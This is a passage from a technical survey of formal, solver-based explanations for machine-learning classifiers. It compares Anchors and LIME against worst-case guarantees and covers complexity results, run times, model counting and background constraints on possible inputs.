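The snake's highest score is 0.0290, for "reptile", so the model predicts that class. Each animal in the data has 17 features, but ten of them appear in no tree and can be freed at once, which leaves seven.

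Five of those must stay in every explanation. If feathers were free, a completion with feathers would score 0.2853 as a bird, which is higher than the reptile score. In the same way, milk would give 0.3615 for mammal, fins 0.1946 for fish, six legs 0.1842 for bug, and the lack of a backbone 0.1088 for invertebrate.

The explanation needs only one of the other two features, the tail or "venomous". If it includes the tail and leaves "venomous" free, the reptile score can drop to −0.0445, but with the other six features fixed, no other class scores above −0.0537, so the prediction holds. If it includes "venomous" and leaves the tail free, the prediction also holds, because a tailless animal scores 0.0079 as an amphibian, which is still below the reptile score of 0.0290. If both are free, a tailless animal without venom scores 0.0079 as an amphibian and −0.0445 as a reptile, and the prediction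 changes.

The pit viper therefore has exactly two abductive explanations. Both say that the animal has a backbone and has no feathers, milk, fins or legs. One adds that it has a tail, and the other adds that it is venomous. Ignatiev and colleagues print the version with the tail, which the deletion algorithm returns if it tests "venomous" first. The rule Anchors gave for this snake is shorter, with four conditions, but it has a counterexample.

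The version with the tail also shows that an explanation of this kind may reveal little about how the model works. Venom is the only feature that raises the reptile score, and it is missing from the list. The six listed features guarantee the prediction by keeping the scores of all other classes down. Fixing the number of legs at zero is also stricter than necessary, since any number except six would preserve the guarantee.

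Other animals need much less. For a bear, milk alone is enough, because the mammal score of 0.3615 exceeds every score that another class can reach.

### How the difficulty depends on the model

With a single decision tree, one pass through the tree can check whether a fixed set of features guarantees the prediction. It does if the set conflicts with every path that ends in a different class. Finding an abductive explanation takes n such passes. Finding the smallest one is NP-hard even for a single tree, because it requires choosing the fewest features that block all those paths, and a tree can encode any hitting set problem in this form.

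For tree ensembles and neural networks, the check itself is hard because the prediction depends on the combined effect of many separate parts. Finding a counterexample is an NP-complete problem, although confirming one takes only one run of the model. The deletion algorithm may have to repeat this search n times.

Finding the smallest explanation is harder still, because the solver has to establish that there is a set of k features for which every completion keeps the prediction. Koriche and colleagues cite proofs that this is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for random forests and neural networks. Computer scientists believe that such problems would stay hard even for a machine that could find counterexamples instantly, since there could still be exponentially many candidate sets to try. Asking only for very short explanations doesn't remove the difficulty. Koriche and colleagues also cite a result that makes it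 unlikely that any algorithm for neural networks could run in time that grows only polynomially with the number of features, with k affecting only a constant factor.

Linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, are an exception. Suppose four yes-or-no features have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, all are at 1, and the lender approves if the total is at least 6. With nothing fixed, the total could drop to 0. Fixing a feature raises this worst case by the feature's weight, so taking the largest weights first reaches 6 with the fewest features. Fixing the features with weights 4 and 3 guarantees a total of at least 7. The features with weights 3, 2 and 1 also form an abductive explanation, but a longer one. In general, the amount each feature adds depends on its weight, its current value and its worst possible value. Sorting n features by that amount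 takes time proportional to n log n.

*Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) gave this algorithm and extended it to naive Bayes. The smallest explanation of a naive Bayes decision is therefore easy to compute, even though converting the whole classifier into a decision diagram is NP-hard.

| Model | Check a fixed set | Find an abductive explanation | Find a smallest one |
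|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, naive Bayes | One pass over the features | n log n time | n log n time |
| Single decision tree | One pass through the tree | n passes | NP-hard |
| Tree ensemble | NP-complete search for a counterexample | Up to n searches | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Neural network | NP-complete search for a counterexample | Up to n searches | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |

These results concern the worst case. Marques-Silva objects to using them to judge what is feasible in practice, and points out that solvers for logic and integer programming have improved enormously over two decades and often do well on problems that are hard in theory. Whether they do well here depends on the model being explained.

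### Run times

It held for the boosted trees that Ignatiev and colleagues tested in 2019, on five datasets with 9 to 21 features. Each model had 50 trees per class, and each tree was at most three splits deep. On four of the datasets, checking a given fixed set took 0.05 to 0.17 seconds on average, running the deletion algorithm took 0.12 to 0.41 seconds, and finding a smallest explanation took 0.23 to 1.58 seconds. On the German credit dataset, which had the most features, the three tasks took 1.3, 8.3 and 63 seconds.

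For linear models, computing an explanation with a guarantee is now faster than computing one without. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) computes smallest explanations for linear classifiers that can decline to decide when the score falls between two thresholds. For a classifier that distinguishes handwritten threes from eights in 784-pixel images, its method took 23 milliseconds per classified image, while Anchors took 258 seconds. The method is faster partly because it has access to the model's weights, which Anchors does not use.

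When the classifier declines to decide, an explanation must keep the score from crossing either threshold. Choosing the largest contributions first no longer works, so Fernandes and Rocha use integer programming. Integer programming is NP-hard in general, but solving it took only 167 milliseconds per image. The classifier declined to decide on only about three of the 41 images, but the times on nine smaller datasets were all below 6 milliseconds.

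Computation time becomes a serious problem with neural networks. In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues explained networks with one hidden layer of at most 20 neurons. On datasets with 9 to 32 features, finding an abductive explanation took less than a second on average. On MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, it took about 53 seconds, even though each network distinguished between only two digits. No search for a smallest explanation on MNIST finished within an hour.

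Two papers from 2026 speed up the same method. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) divides the input domain before calling the solver. If a feature can range from 0 to 10, for example, the solver checks 0 to 5 and 5 to 10 separately. Within a smaller range, some neurons are always on or always off, so the solver needs fewer switches.

Slicing does not weaken the guarantee. Queiroz and colleagues prove that a fixed set passes on the whole domain exactly when it passes on every slice. The slices cover the domain, so any counterexample lies in at least one of them. The method therefore returns the same explanations as it would without slicing, and only the run time changes.

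Their results also show how quickly computation time rises with depth. The table gives the total seconds needed to explain a sample of test cases for networks with 16 neurons in each hidden layer. The last column shows the effect of slicing three randomly chosen features.

| Dataset (features) | 2 hidden layers | 3 hidden layers | 4 hidden layers | 4 hidden layers, sliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto (25) | 13 | 56 | 387 | 460 |
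| Hepatitis (19) | 4 | 16 | 463 | 626 |
| Australian (14) | 32 | 150 | 6,156 | 3,867 |
| Heart (13) | 10 | 70 | 3,318 | 1,974 |
| Glass (9) | 6 | 39 | 218 | 171 |

Without slicing, the computation took 31 to 344 times as long with four hidden layers as with two. Slicing cut the time by 21% to 40% on three of the five deepest networks and increased it on the other two. With two hidden layers, slicing increased the time on every dataset. Slicing seems to help when it removes many switches, but Queiroz and colleagues did not choose the features with that in mind.

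Before calling the solver, Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, try a test that takes less computation. They calculate a range for each neuron from the ranges of its inputs, layer by layer. In one example, freeing a feature leaves the predicted class with a score between 1.1 and 1.7 and the other class with a score between 0.4 and 1.0. The ranges do not overlap, so the feature can be left out of the explanation. An overlap is inconclusive because the calculated ranges may be wider than the true ones. In that case they run the solver, using the calculated ranges to simplify its problem.

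This also leaves the explanations unchanged. For 20 MNIST images and a network with six layers of eight neurons, it cut the time from 459 to 126 seconds per image. On a smaller MNIST network, however, the total time rose from 1,456 to 2,444 seconds. The solver accounted for almost none of the remaining time in either case, which suggests that a more efficient program for calculating the ranges could save much more.

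Even after these improvements, the largest networks in both papers have only a few dozen to about a hundred neurons. Tools for proving that networks are robust can handle larger networks, but their guarantees usually cover only inputs near a given input.

### Long explanations

A guarantee over the whole domain often needs many features. On MNIST, the 2018 explanations contained 64% of the pixels on average, or about 500. On 12 smaller datasets, the average explanation contained 29% to 87% of the features. In nine of those datasets, the explanation for at least one input contained every feature. Koriche and colleagues think abductive explanations are often too complex for practical use.

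Searching for the smallest explanation helps only a little. The search finished on nine of the 12 datasets and shortened the average explanation by 0.1 to 2 features. The reduction was larger for boosted trees on the German credit data, from 9.0 features to 6.3.

Another response is to choose the order of deletion with the reader in mind. When Ignatiev and colleagues tested the pixels from the top left to the bottom right, the explanation of a digit consisted mostly of the bottom of the image. When they started with the pixels farthest from the center, the explanation was concentrated in the middle. Both explanations are valid, and people may find the second easier to interpret, but neither is short. Some of the length is unavoidable because the strokes of a 1 can lie inside the shape of a 3. To guarantee that a network classifies the image as a 1 rather than a 3, the explanation must also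 fix some of the dark pixels where the rest of the 3 would be.

The length of an explanation can also depend on the classifier. For one Republican member of Congress, the shortest explanations from the Bayesian classifier of Shih and colleagues contained nine of the 16 votes. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same data and found explanations of three to five votes for the same person. They suggest that the networks may generalize better. Both methods are exact, so the difference must come from the classifiers. For the Bayesian classifier, fixing any eight of this person's votes still leaves some combination of the other eight that changes the prediction, and a shorter list would be easier to read but would hide this.

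### The encoded model and the deployed one

The proof applies to the formula, and the deployed program may behave differently, for example because of rounding. Suppose a lender approves when 0.1a + 0.2b ≤ 0.3, where a and b are yes-or-no warning flags. In exact arithmetic the sum never exceeds 0.3, so the lender approves everyone, and the empty set explains every approval. But in the floating-point arithmetic that most programs use, 0.1 + 0.2 is 0.30000000000000004. The deployed program refuses applicants with both flags, so the empty set doesn't guarantee approval there, even though it was proven to for the formula.

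A safety margin can prevent this. The solver can check whether another class can come within some small distance of winning, rather than only whether it can tie or win. If none can, and the distance is larger than any possible rounding error, the guarantee also holds for the deployed program. In the zoo model, the closest scores allowed by the explanation with the tail are −0.0445 and −0.0537, which are much too far apart for rounding to reverse their order.

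Solvers can also introduce rounding errors. Z3, which Ignatiev and colleagues used for boosted trees, handles linear arithmetic with exact fractions. CPLEX, which all the neural network experiments above used, relies on floating-point arithmetic and tolerates tiny violations of the constraints. When scores are nearly tied, a CPLEX result that no counterexample exists is therefore not a strict proof.

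The encoding must also describe the right domain. Fernandes and Rocha scaled every feature to between 0 and 1 and let it vary only within that range. If the scaling limits come from past data, the proof doesn't cover an applicant with a higher income than anyone in that data.

Marques-Silva argues that trustworthy explanations require certified results as well as rigorous definitions and algorithms. A solver can certify a result by outputting a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. This guards against errors in the solver, but not against a formula that misdescribes the deployed model. Counterexamples are easier to trust, because anyone with access to the model can run it on the counterexample and see whether the prediction changes.

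## How often do anchors fail the worst-case test?

In the largest published check, about 64% of anchors failed worst-case entailment, but the rate ranged from 3% to 99.7% across datasets. Researchers run such checks by using a solver to search for a counterexample to each rule that Anchors returns. The pit viper in the previous section is an example of a failure.

### A pit viper and a toad

In 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues ran Anchors on their simple model for classifying animals. Anchors gave four conditions to explain why the model classified the pit viper as a reptile: no hair, no milk, not toothed and no fins. A toad in the same dataset meets all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

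The model does not use hair or teeth, so two of the four conditions cannot affect any prediction. (Ignatiev and colleagues print the third condition as "not toothed" in one place and "toothed" in another, but this makes no difference to the model's predictions.) The conditions on milk and fins do rule out mammals and fish, but they leave five of the features the model tests unconstrained: tail, feathers, six legs, backbone and venom.

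Those five yes-or-no tests have 32 possible combinations of answers. Given the model's scores, "reptile" requires a backbone, no feathers and a number of legs other than six. Four combinations meet these requirements, but the one with no tail and no venom, which is the toad's, gives "amphibian". If the answers are independent and equally likely, the precision of the rule is 3/32, or about 0.09. If the number of legs instead has six equally likely values, one of which is six, the precision rises only to 5/32.

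Many of the 32 combinations describe no real animal, so 3/32 is not the rule's error rate on real animals. But some counterexamples are ordinary animals, such as the toad. Birds are also counterexamples, because they fit the "not toothed" version of the rule but the model classifies them as birds by their feathers.

### Checking 15,467 inputs

Ignatiev and colleagues repeated the check on the larger boosted tree models described earlier, which had 50 trees per class. Three of their datasets came from the Anchors paper. The other two were COMPAS, which concerns criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, and the German credit data. For every distinct input, they generated one explanation with Anchors and one with LIME, then used the solver to look for a counterexample to each.

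| Dataset | Distinct inputs | Anchors that failed | LIME explanations that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (adult) | 5,579 | 80.5% | 61.3% |
| Loan repayment (lending) | 4,414 | 3.0% | 24.0% |
| Re-arrest (recidivism) | 3,696 | 99.4% | 94.1% |
| COMPAS | 778 | 84.4% | 71.9% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 99.7% | 85.3% |

LIME failed less often than Anchors on four of the five datasets, but it had an advantage in explanation length. LIME takes the number of features to return as an input, and Ignatiev and colleagues set that number to the size of an explanation they had already proven sufficient. Anchors determines its own length and usually returned fewer features. Fixing more features can never create a counterexample, so the longer LIME explanations were more likely to pass, whether or not their features were better.

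Length also explains much of the difference between datasets. The next table gives the average number of features in the anchors, in the explanations after Ignatiev and colleagues corrected them, and in the smallest explanations that passed.

| Dataset | Anchor | After correction | Smallest that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Loan repayment | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Re-arrest | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
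| COMPAS | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| German credit | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 |

On the loan repayment data, one feature often determines the decision, so a one-condition anchor can guarantee it. Ribeiro and colleagues had noticed the same thing with their own model, where a very high or very low credit score was sufficient by itself. On the re-arrest data, no explanation with fewer than four features passed for any input, so every anchor with three or fewer conditions failed. On the German credit data, every anchor with one or two conditions failed.

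Few anchors included features they didn't need. At most 1.7% of the anchors on any dataset passed the test and would still have passed with a feature removed. For LIME explanations, this figure reached 20.6% on COMPAS.

### Repairing a failed anchor

To correct a failed anchor, Ignatiev and colleagues run the deletion algorithm so that it tries to free the features outside the anchor before those inside it. The result therefore tends to keep as much of the original rule as possible.

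For the pit viper, the repaired rule is the six-feature explanation from the previous section that includes the tail. It keeps the anchor's conditions on milk and fins, drops those on hair and teeth, and adds conditions on feathers, backbone, legs and tail.

This procedure may not find the smallest possible change to the anchor, which would be much harder to compute. If an anchor passes the test, the ordinary deletion algorithm can instead start from the anchor's features and remove any unnecessary ones.

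### From a count to a precision

The solver's verdict doesn't show how common counterexamples are. A rule fails whether it has one counterexample among a billion completions or is wrong half the time. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019) used model counting to measure how often rules are wrong.

Narodytska and colleagues studied binarized neural networks, in which every weight and every neuron's output is either −1 or 1. A formula with only true-or-false variables can describe such a network exactly. They combined this formula with one for the anchor's conditions and one for the allowed inputs. Counting the inputs that satisfy all three gives the number of cases the rule covers. The precision is the share of those cases in which the network repeats its original prediction. The lender's income rule would cover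 32 cases, and the network would repeat its prediction in 31 of them.

Exact counting was not feasible even for these small networks, which had about 25 neurons per layer and needed formulas with 21,000 to 75,000 variables. Narodytska and colleagues therefore used ApproxMC3, a program that estimates the number of solutions to a formula. It divides the solutions at random into small groups of similar size, counts the solutions in one group and multiplies by the number of groups.

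The formal guarantee on these estimates is weak. With the study's settings, each count has at least an 80% probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the truth. A ratio of two such counts could be off by a factor of 3.24, so an estimated precision of 0.65 could in principle mean a true precision anywhere from 0.2 to 1. In practice the program is much more accurate. Earlier tests found errors of around 4%, and Narodytska and colleagues saw similar errors in their own trials with ratios. Their results depend on this observed accuracy, but the gaps they found are too large for errors of 4% to explain.

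Narodytska and colleagues generated anchors for 300 random test inputs from each of three datasets. The average precision that Anchors reported was about 0.99. The table shows how much this differed from the counted precision, first over all completions and then over those near the explained input.

| Dataset | Mean gap, all completions | Mean gap, nearby completions |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.34 | 0.20 |
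| Re-arrest | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Loan repayment | 0.13 | 0.08 |

On the income data, a gap of 0.34 implies that roughly one in three completions changed the prediction, so counterexamples to these rules were common in the formal input domain.

A completion is "nearby" if it differs from the explained input on at most half of the features outside the anchor. This limit can exclude most completions. If ten features are free and each has five equally likely values, a random completion differs from the input on eight of them on average, and only about 3% of completions differ on five or fewer. Anchors did better on nearby completions, as expected of a method meant to explain local behavior, but on the income and re-arrest data about one nearby completion in five was still a counterexample.

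The loan repayment results also differ a lot between models. With boosted trees, 97% of anchors had no counterexample, so the average precision across all anchors must have been at least 0.97. With binarized networks, average precision was only about 0.86.

### Three sources of the gap

Anchors can fail these tests because its threshold permits some failures, its samples were misleading, or it sampled from a different distribution than the test uses.

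The 0.95 precision threshold permits some counterexamples, and one is enough to fail the solver's test, so the threshold could explain every failure there. It cannot explain much of the gap found by counting, because counted precision would stay at 0.95 or above if the threshold were the only cause.

Sampling error explains even less. A rule with a true precision of 0.65 under the sampling distribution has about a one in 100 billion chance of producing 59 unchanged predictions in a row, the shortest run that qualifies under the published settings. For Alibi's minimum of 22, the chance is still only about one in 13,000. Narodytska and colleagues point out that ordinary sampling could measure precision over all completions very efficiently. They needed a counting program only because they also wanted to restrict the inputs, for example to a neighborhood.

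The main cause must therefore be the difference in distribution. Anchors samples the remaining features from real rows, whereas the count gives equal weight to every combination, including many that no real person has. A rule can have a precision of 0.99 on the first distribution and 0.65 on the second even when both calculations are correct.

*Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) tested Anchors on single decision trees, for which precision over all completions is easy to compute exactly. Anchors ran twice on up to 500 inputs per dataset, once sampling from the training data and once from rows drawn uniformly from the input domain. The precision threshold was 0.95 both times.

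| Dataset | Precision, training rows | Precision, uniform rows | Conditions, training rows | Conditions, uniform rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 76.8% | 93.7% | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| Dermatology | 32.9% | 87.2% | 4.8 | 13.1 |
| Chess endgames (kr-vs-kp) | 69.4% | 97.3% | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| Soybean | 33.6% | 75.0% | 8.6 | 19.2 |
| Letter | 71.3% | 66.3% | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| Spambase | 63.3% | 65.3% | 6.3 | 28.0 |
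| Texture | 32.2% | 31.6% | 16.5 | 17.5 |

On the first four datasets, matching the distribution raised average precision by 17 to 54 percentage points, which supports the explanation above, though only the chess data, of all seven datasets, reached 95%. Matching made almost no difference on the other three, so something else must also have gone wrong there. The cause may be that these three datasets consist of numerical measurements. Anchors restricts such features to ranges, whereas the exact calculation holds them at single values, so the two may not have scored quite the same rule.

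The anchors also included many features that the trees had not used. A decision tree reaches its prediction by testing features along one path, so fixing those features guarantees the prediction, but 17% to 86% of the features in the anchors were not on that path. As with the pit viper's hair and teeth, the rules included irrelevant features while leaving out some that mattered.

### Tests from 2025

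Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, found failures without checking each anchor with a solver. They reran the original Anchors experiments on the three tabular datasets with four kinds of model, then searched for conflicts, which are pairs of anchors that predict different classes but could both apply to the same input. At least one anchor in each conflicting pair must have a counterexample.

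They found conflicts in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The table gives the percentage of pairs with opposite predictions that conflicted.

| Model | Income | Re-arrest | Loan repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 4.03 | 0.31 | 2.47 |
| Random forest | 3.27 | 0.25 | 1.18 |
| Neural network | 3.61 | 0.52 | 1.07 |
| Logistic regression | 7.86 | 7.81 | 9.38 |

These percentages measure how often pairs of anchors conflict, not how often single anchors fail. An anchor can have many counterexamples without conflicting with another anchor in the collection. For example, only 0.31% of the pairs for boosted trees conflicted on the re-arrest data, although in 2019 the solver had found counterexamples to 99.4% of anchors for a similar model. Siala and colleagues counted pairs of opposing anchors that could both apply to some input in the domain, even if no real person matched that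 input. The conflicts therefore don't refute the view of Ribeiro and colleagues that two opposing anchors are unlikely to apply to the same test case.

Siala and colleagues suggest that anchors are better when the model predicts better. That fits the re-arrest data, where logistic regression had by far the lowest accuracy and the most conflicts. On the loan data, however, logistic regression was the second most accurate of the four models on test rows and still had the most conflicts. Another explanation is that anchors for logistic regression apply to more inputs, as they did in the 2018 experiments, and broad rules tend to overlap more often.

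For larger neural networks, a complete search for counterexamples is rarely practical, but trying a few well-chosen completions can still show that an anchor fails. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) reports such tests for a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. The anchors contained about 9% of the pixels on average. 91% of them preserved the prediction when the remaining pixels took random values, but only 16% did when those pixels were all black.

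An image with a few original pixels on a black background is a valid completion. At least 84% of these anchors therefore fail worst-case entailment, even though most pass the random test. 97.5% of the anchors withstood an attack that could make only small changes to each pixel outside the anchor.

The differences were similar for text. For movie reviews classified by the language model BERT, 89% of anchors preserved the prediction when random words replaced the rest of the review, but only 40% did when a placeholder replaced each of those words. Whether a row of placeholders should count as a possible input is debatable. But on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, only 35% of anchors preserved the prediction even with random words.

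### Do the other features matter?

Ribeiro and colleagues could reply that these tests hold Anchors to a promise it never made. Their formal definition allows some counterexamples.

Their own results support this defense. For boosted trees, the average precision of anchors on separate test rows was 96.2% on the income data, 94.8% on the re-arrest data and 99.3% on the loan data. In the solver's test, 80.5%, 99.4% and 3.0% of anchors failed, respectively. The two studies configured their boosted trees differently, but the figures are compatible because nearly every anchor on the re-arrest data can have a counterexample somewhere in the domain while real people seldom match one.

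Ribeiro and colleagues also describe the method informally in stronger terms, writing that an anchor fixes the prediction so that changes to the other features "do not matter". Marques-Silva takes this literally and argues that an anchor should pass the worst-case test. By that standard, most anchors in the 2019 results were incorrect on four of the five datasets.

Marques-Silva's quotation leaves out the next sentence, in which Ribeiro and colleagues weaken the claim by saying that the prediction is "(almost) always the same" when the anchor holds. Together, the two sentences describe a rule with rare exceptions, as does the formal definition. It seems unfair to call a rule incorrect for having exceptions that its definition allows.

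Anchors checks that changes to features outside the anchor rarely alter the prediction among inputs like those it sampled. This does not show that those features "do not matter." The pit viper's tail and venom matter to the model, since changing both switches the prediction from reptile to amphibian. A loan applicant who reads that only income and marital status mattered could reasonably conclude that no other fact in the application could have led to a refusal, but a precision of 0.99 does not support that conclusion.

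The failure rates also depend on which inputs the test allows. Marques-Silva acknowledges that the 2019 test treats every combination of feature values as possible, and notes that the results were less negative on average when Yu and colleagues accounted for background constraints.

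## Should impossible inputs count as counterexamples?

Under worst-case entailment, any combination of feature values can defeat an explanation, even one that no real person could have. Researchers call such combinations off-manifold inputs because they picture real data as a thin surface, or manifold, inside the larger input domain. In the main experiment on this question, ruling out these inputs raised the pass rate for anchors from between 7% and 24% to more than 70%. Ruling them out can also make some strange explanations valid.

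### The unmarried husband

Yu and colleagues use census records from the income dataset to illustrate the problem. One record describes a married man with a high-school education who works in sales and whose household relationship is "husband". A decision list (a series of if-then rules tried in order) predicts that he has a high income. The only abductive explanation fixes his education, occupation, household relationship and marital status.

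Marital status has to be in the explanation because changing it alone can flip the prediction. But the counterexample is an unmarried husband. If every husband is married, "husband" already implies the marital status, so the other three features are enough.

The solver applies a background constraint φ by adding it to the formula it already checks. For a fixed set S, a model M and a prediction π, S ∧ M ∧ φ ∧ ¬π must now be unsatisfiable, so an input that violates φ no longer counts as a counterexample. The deletion algorithm works as before.

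Gorji and Rubin show that the treatment of impossible inputs can greatly affect the length of an explanation. Their definition in effect assumes that each impossible input receives the prediction being explained, so none counts as a counterexample. Explanations of approvals become as long as they can be if we instead assume that the classifier rejects all impossible inputs, because every one is then a counterexample. For a decision tree that predicts recovery from head injury, this second assumption produced a reason that specified the patient's status for every age band and every grade of several clinical scales, while their own definition gave a reason with three conditions.

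Constraints often shorten abductive explanations, because a set of fixed features that guarantees the decision for all completions also guarantees it for the possible ones. Every abductive explanation therefore contains one that is valid under the constraint. Contrastive explanations tend to get longer under a constraint. Any change that flips the decision and yields a possible person would also flip it without the constraint, so each constrained contrastive explanation contains an unconstrained one.

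Some contrastive explanations disappear altogether when impossible inputs are excluded. Suppose a classifier reports whether a + b + c is odd, and a always equals b. Changing a alone would flip the answer but is impossible, and changing a and b together has no effect on the answer, so only changing c can flip it.

### Scoring the explanations again

Gorji and Rubin took their constraints from knowledge of the subject or from the way the data were encoded, while Yu and colleagues extracted theirs automatically. Their program treats each feature in turn as the class to predict and lists short if-then rules for it that have no exceptions in the training rows. A typical rule is "If the relationship is husband, the status is married."

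They applied this to 24 public datasets. They divided the numerical features into four, five or six ranges, which gave 62 versions of the datasets. The program found an average of 1,964 rules per dataset when rules were limited to five feature values. The rules were about 99% accurate on held-out rows.

Yu and colleagues then trained decision lists, boosted trees and binarized neural networks, and explained their predictions with Anchors, LIME and SHAP. SHAP, like LIME, scores every feature, but it uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. To turn these scores into fixed sets, the team kept the features whose scores favored the prediction. The table shows the share of explanations that were sufficient, first over the whole input domain and then over the inputs that obey the mined rules.

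| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 24.0% → 73.9% | 13.9% → 73.0% | 6.6% → 70.1% |
| LIME | 6.1% → 31.1% | 38.3% → 60.6% | 8.2% → 47.9% |
| SHAP | 49.5% → 91.7% | 72.9% → 93.8% | 58.9% → 95.0% |

The low scores without constraints fit the high failure rates from 2019. Adding constraints can only remove counterexamples, so no score could have fallen. For each kind of model, about two-thirds of the anchors that had failed without constraints passed with them, because all their counterexamples broke at least one mined rule. More than a quarter of all anchors still failed.

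SHAP's lead is weaker evidence than it looks because its fixed sets could be any length, and longer sets pass more easily. Most of the correct explanations from all three methods contained features that the solver could remove, and the rules made even more features removable.

The next table gives the average number of features in the smallest abductive explanation, before and after Yu and colleagues added the rules.

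| Dataset | Decision list | Boosted trees | Binarized network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 7.5 → 3.7 | 5.0 → 2.8 | 7.5 → 3.0 |
| COMPAS | 5.7 → 3.7 | 3.9 → 3.1 | 4.4 → 2.8 |
| Loan repayment | 5.3 → 4.3 | 2.0 → 1.8 | 4.4 → 2.5 |
| Re-arrest | 9.5 → 5.6 | 6.0 → 4.0 | 7.0 → 4.0 |

These are large reductions for a method that keeps its guarantee, at least for people whose data satisfy the rules. Contrastive explanations grew, as expected, because many of the small changes that had flipped a prediction described an impossible person. For boosted trees on the income data, the average size of the smallest contrastive explanation rose from 1.1 features to 2.1. Across all the datasets, the smallest one for some individual boosted-tree predictions grew from one feature to 15.

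### Rules that real people break

The solver applies all the rules together, so their errors add up even if each rule is 99% accurate. If 0.9% of new rows break a typical rule and there are 1,964 rules, a new row breaks about 18 of them on average. This is only a rough guide, because the violations may cluster in a few unusual rows and averages across datasets can mislead. Still, the solver discards any completion that breaks even one rule, and some of the discarded completions probably describe real people.

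The constrained scores may therefore be too high. Some could also be too low, because short rules can't exclude every impossible combination. Yu and colleagues suggest checking the rules against validation data and dropping the inaccurate ones, which would help with common exceptions to the rules but not rare ones.

An input that violates the constraint also can't get a meaningful explanation. Suppose a form lists a man as both "husband" and "widowed", but the constraint requires every husband to be married. No permitted completion has both values, so the pair guarantees a high income and equally guarantees a low one. Yu and colleagues prove their results only for inputs that satisfy the constraint. If a scoring test includes inputs that don't, any anchor that contains the offending values passes automatically.

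### When the constraint does the explaining

Even a correct constraint on the inputs can make an odd explanation valid. Yu and colleagues describe a majority vote among three yes-or-no features, a, b and c. At the input (1, 1, 0) the outcome is positive, and without constraints the only abductive explanation is that a and b are both 1. But if c can be 0 only when a and b are both 1, then c = 0 alone is sufficient for a positive outcome, even though it is a vote against that outcome.

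Suppose a bank uses a classifier to approve loans based on income, savings and whether the applicant has a guarantor. The bank considers applications without a guarantor only from people who have both income and savings, and the classifier approves all of them. If impossible inputs don't count as counterexamples, "You were approved because you had no guarantor" would be a sufficient explanation, even though the classifier counts the missing guarantor against these applicants. They are approved because the bank's entry requirement ensures that they have income and savings.

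Gorji and Rubin found a similar case in tic-tac-toe, with a decision tree that predicts from a final board whether X has won. On one board, X has three in a row along the top. Under the constraint that players alternate, one sufficient reason is that the center, middle-right and bottom-middle squares are empty and O holds the bottom-right corner. This reason doesn't mention any X and relies mostly on the rules of the game. O cannot have completed a line, and the game cannot be a draw with squares still empty, so X must have won.

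Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, call explanations superfluous if they hold only because of such dependencies, and show that a single decision can have exponentially many. To remove them, they compare explanations by coverage, the set of possible inputs to which an explanation applies. They discard an explanation if another valid one covers all the same inputs and at least one more.

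This removes c = 0 as an explanation in the majority vote example. Five inputs are possible under the rule, and c = 0 covers only (1, 1, 0). The condition a = 1 covers that input as well as (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), all with positive outcomes, so it displaces c = 0, as does b = 1.

The remedy makes the computation harder because the solver must also show that no valid explanation has wider coverage. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this check is Π₂ᵖ-complete, so it is about as hard as finding the smallest explanation for a neural network.

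Preferring explanations that apply to more patients can favor longer ones, which is why Gorji and Rubin decided not to require it. One reason for the head-injury prediction requires the patient to be in the first of seven age bands. Another has one more condition, but on age it excludes only the sixth and seventh bands. The second applies to more patients and would replace the first, though some readers would prefer the shorter one.

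Coverage also can't separate features that always occur together. Suppose a lender's classifier looks only at income, and the applicants with an adequate income are exactly those who own a home. Both facts then cover the same applicants. Cooper and Amgoud keep one explanation from each group with equal coverage, and their definition allows that one to be home ownership, which the classifier ignores. An abductive explanation over the whole domain could never include home ownership, because changing it never changes the prediction. Losing that guarantee matters to anyone who wants to know which features a model uses.

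### Explaining from recorded inputs

Cooper and Amgoud also define a simpler way to exclude impossible inputs, which is to test an explanation only on recorded inputs. A fixed set passes if every row in the dataset that shares its values gets the same prediction. The check takes one pass through the rows for any classifier, even a black box. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) contrasts this with checking the whole input domain, which is co-NP-complete.

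In *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2025), Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez reduced the time to find one explanation from order m²n to order mn, for m features and n rows. For each row with a different prediction, their algorithm lists the features on which that row differs from the explained input. It then drops features from the fixed set one at a time, as long as the set still includes at least one feature from every list.

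*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents explanations of this kind as a rigorous alternative to Anchors. They are stricter in that they allow no counterexample in the sample. But as *The Explanation Game* (2025) makes clear, they are rigorous only relative to the sample and match worst-case entailment only when the sample is the entire input domain.

Marques-Silva and his coauthors call these explanations "optimistic". Their example has four yes-or-no features. In a sample of seven rows, the first feature alone suffices for the positive prediction at (1, 1, 1, 1). Three of the nine possible inputs outside the sample have the same value for that feature but a negative prediction, so the explanation must add the second feature once they are included.

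The problem is worse when there are many features, because two or three fixed values may then match only one row. Any such set passes because there are no other matching rows to check. It looks like a short explanation with no known exceptions, even though it has never been tested.

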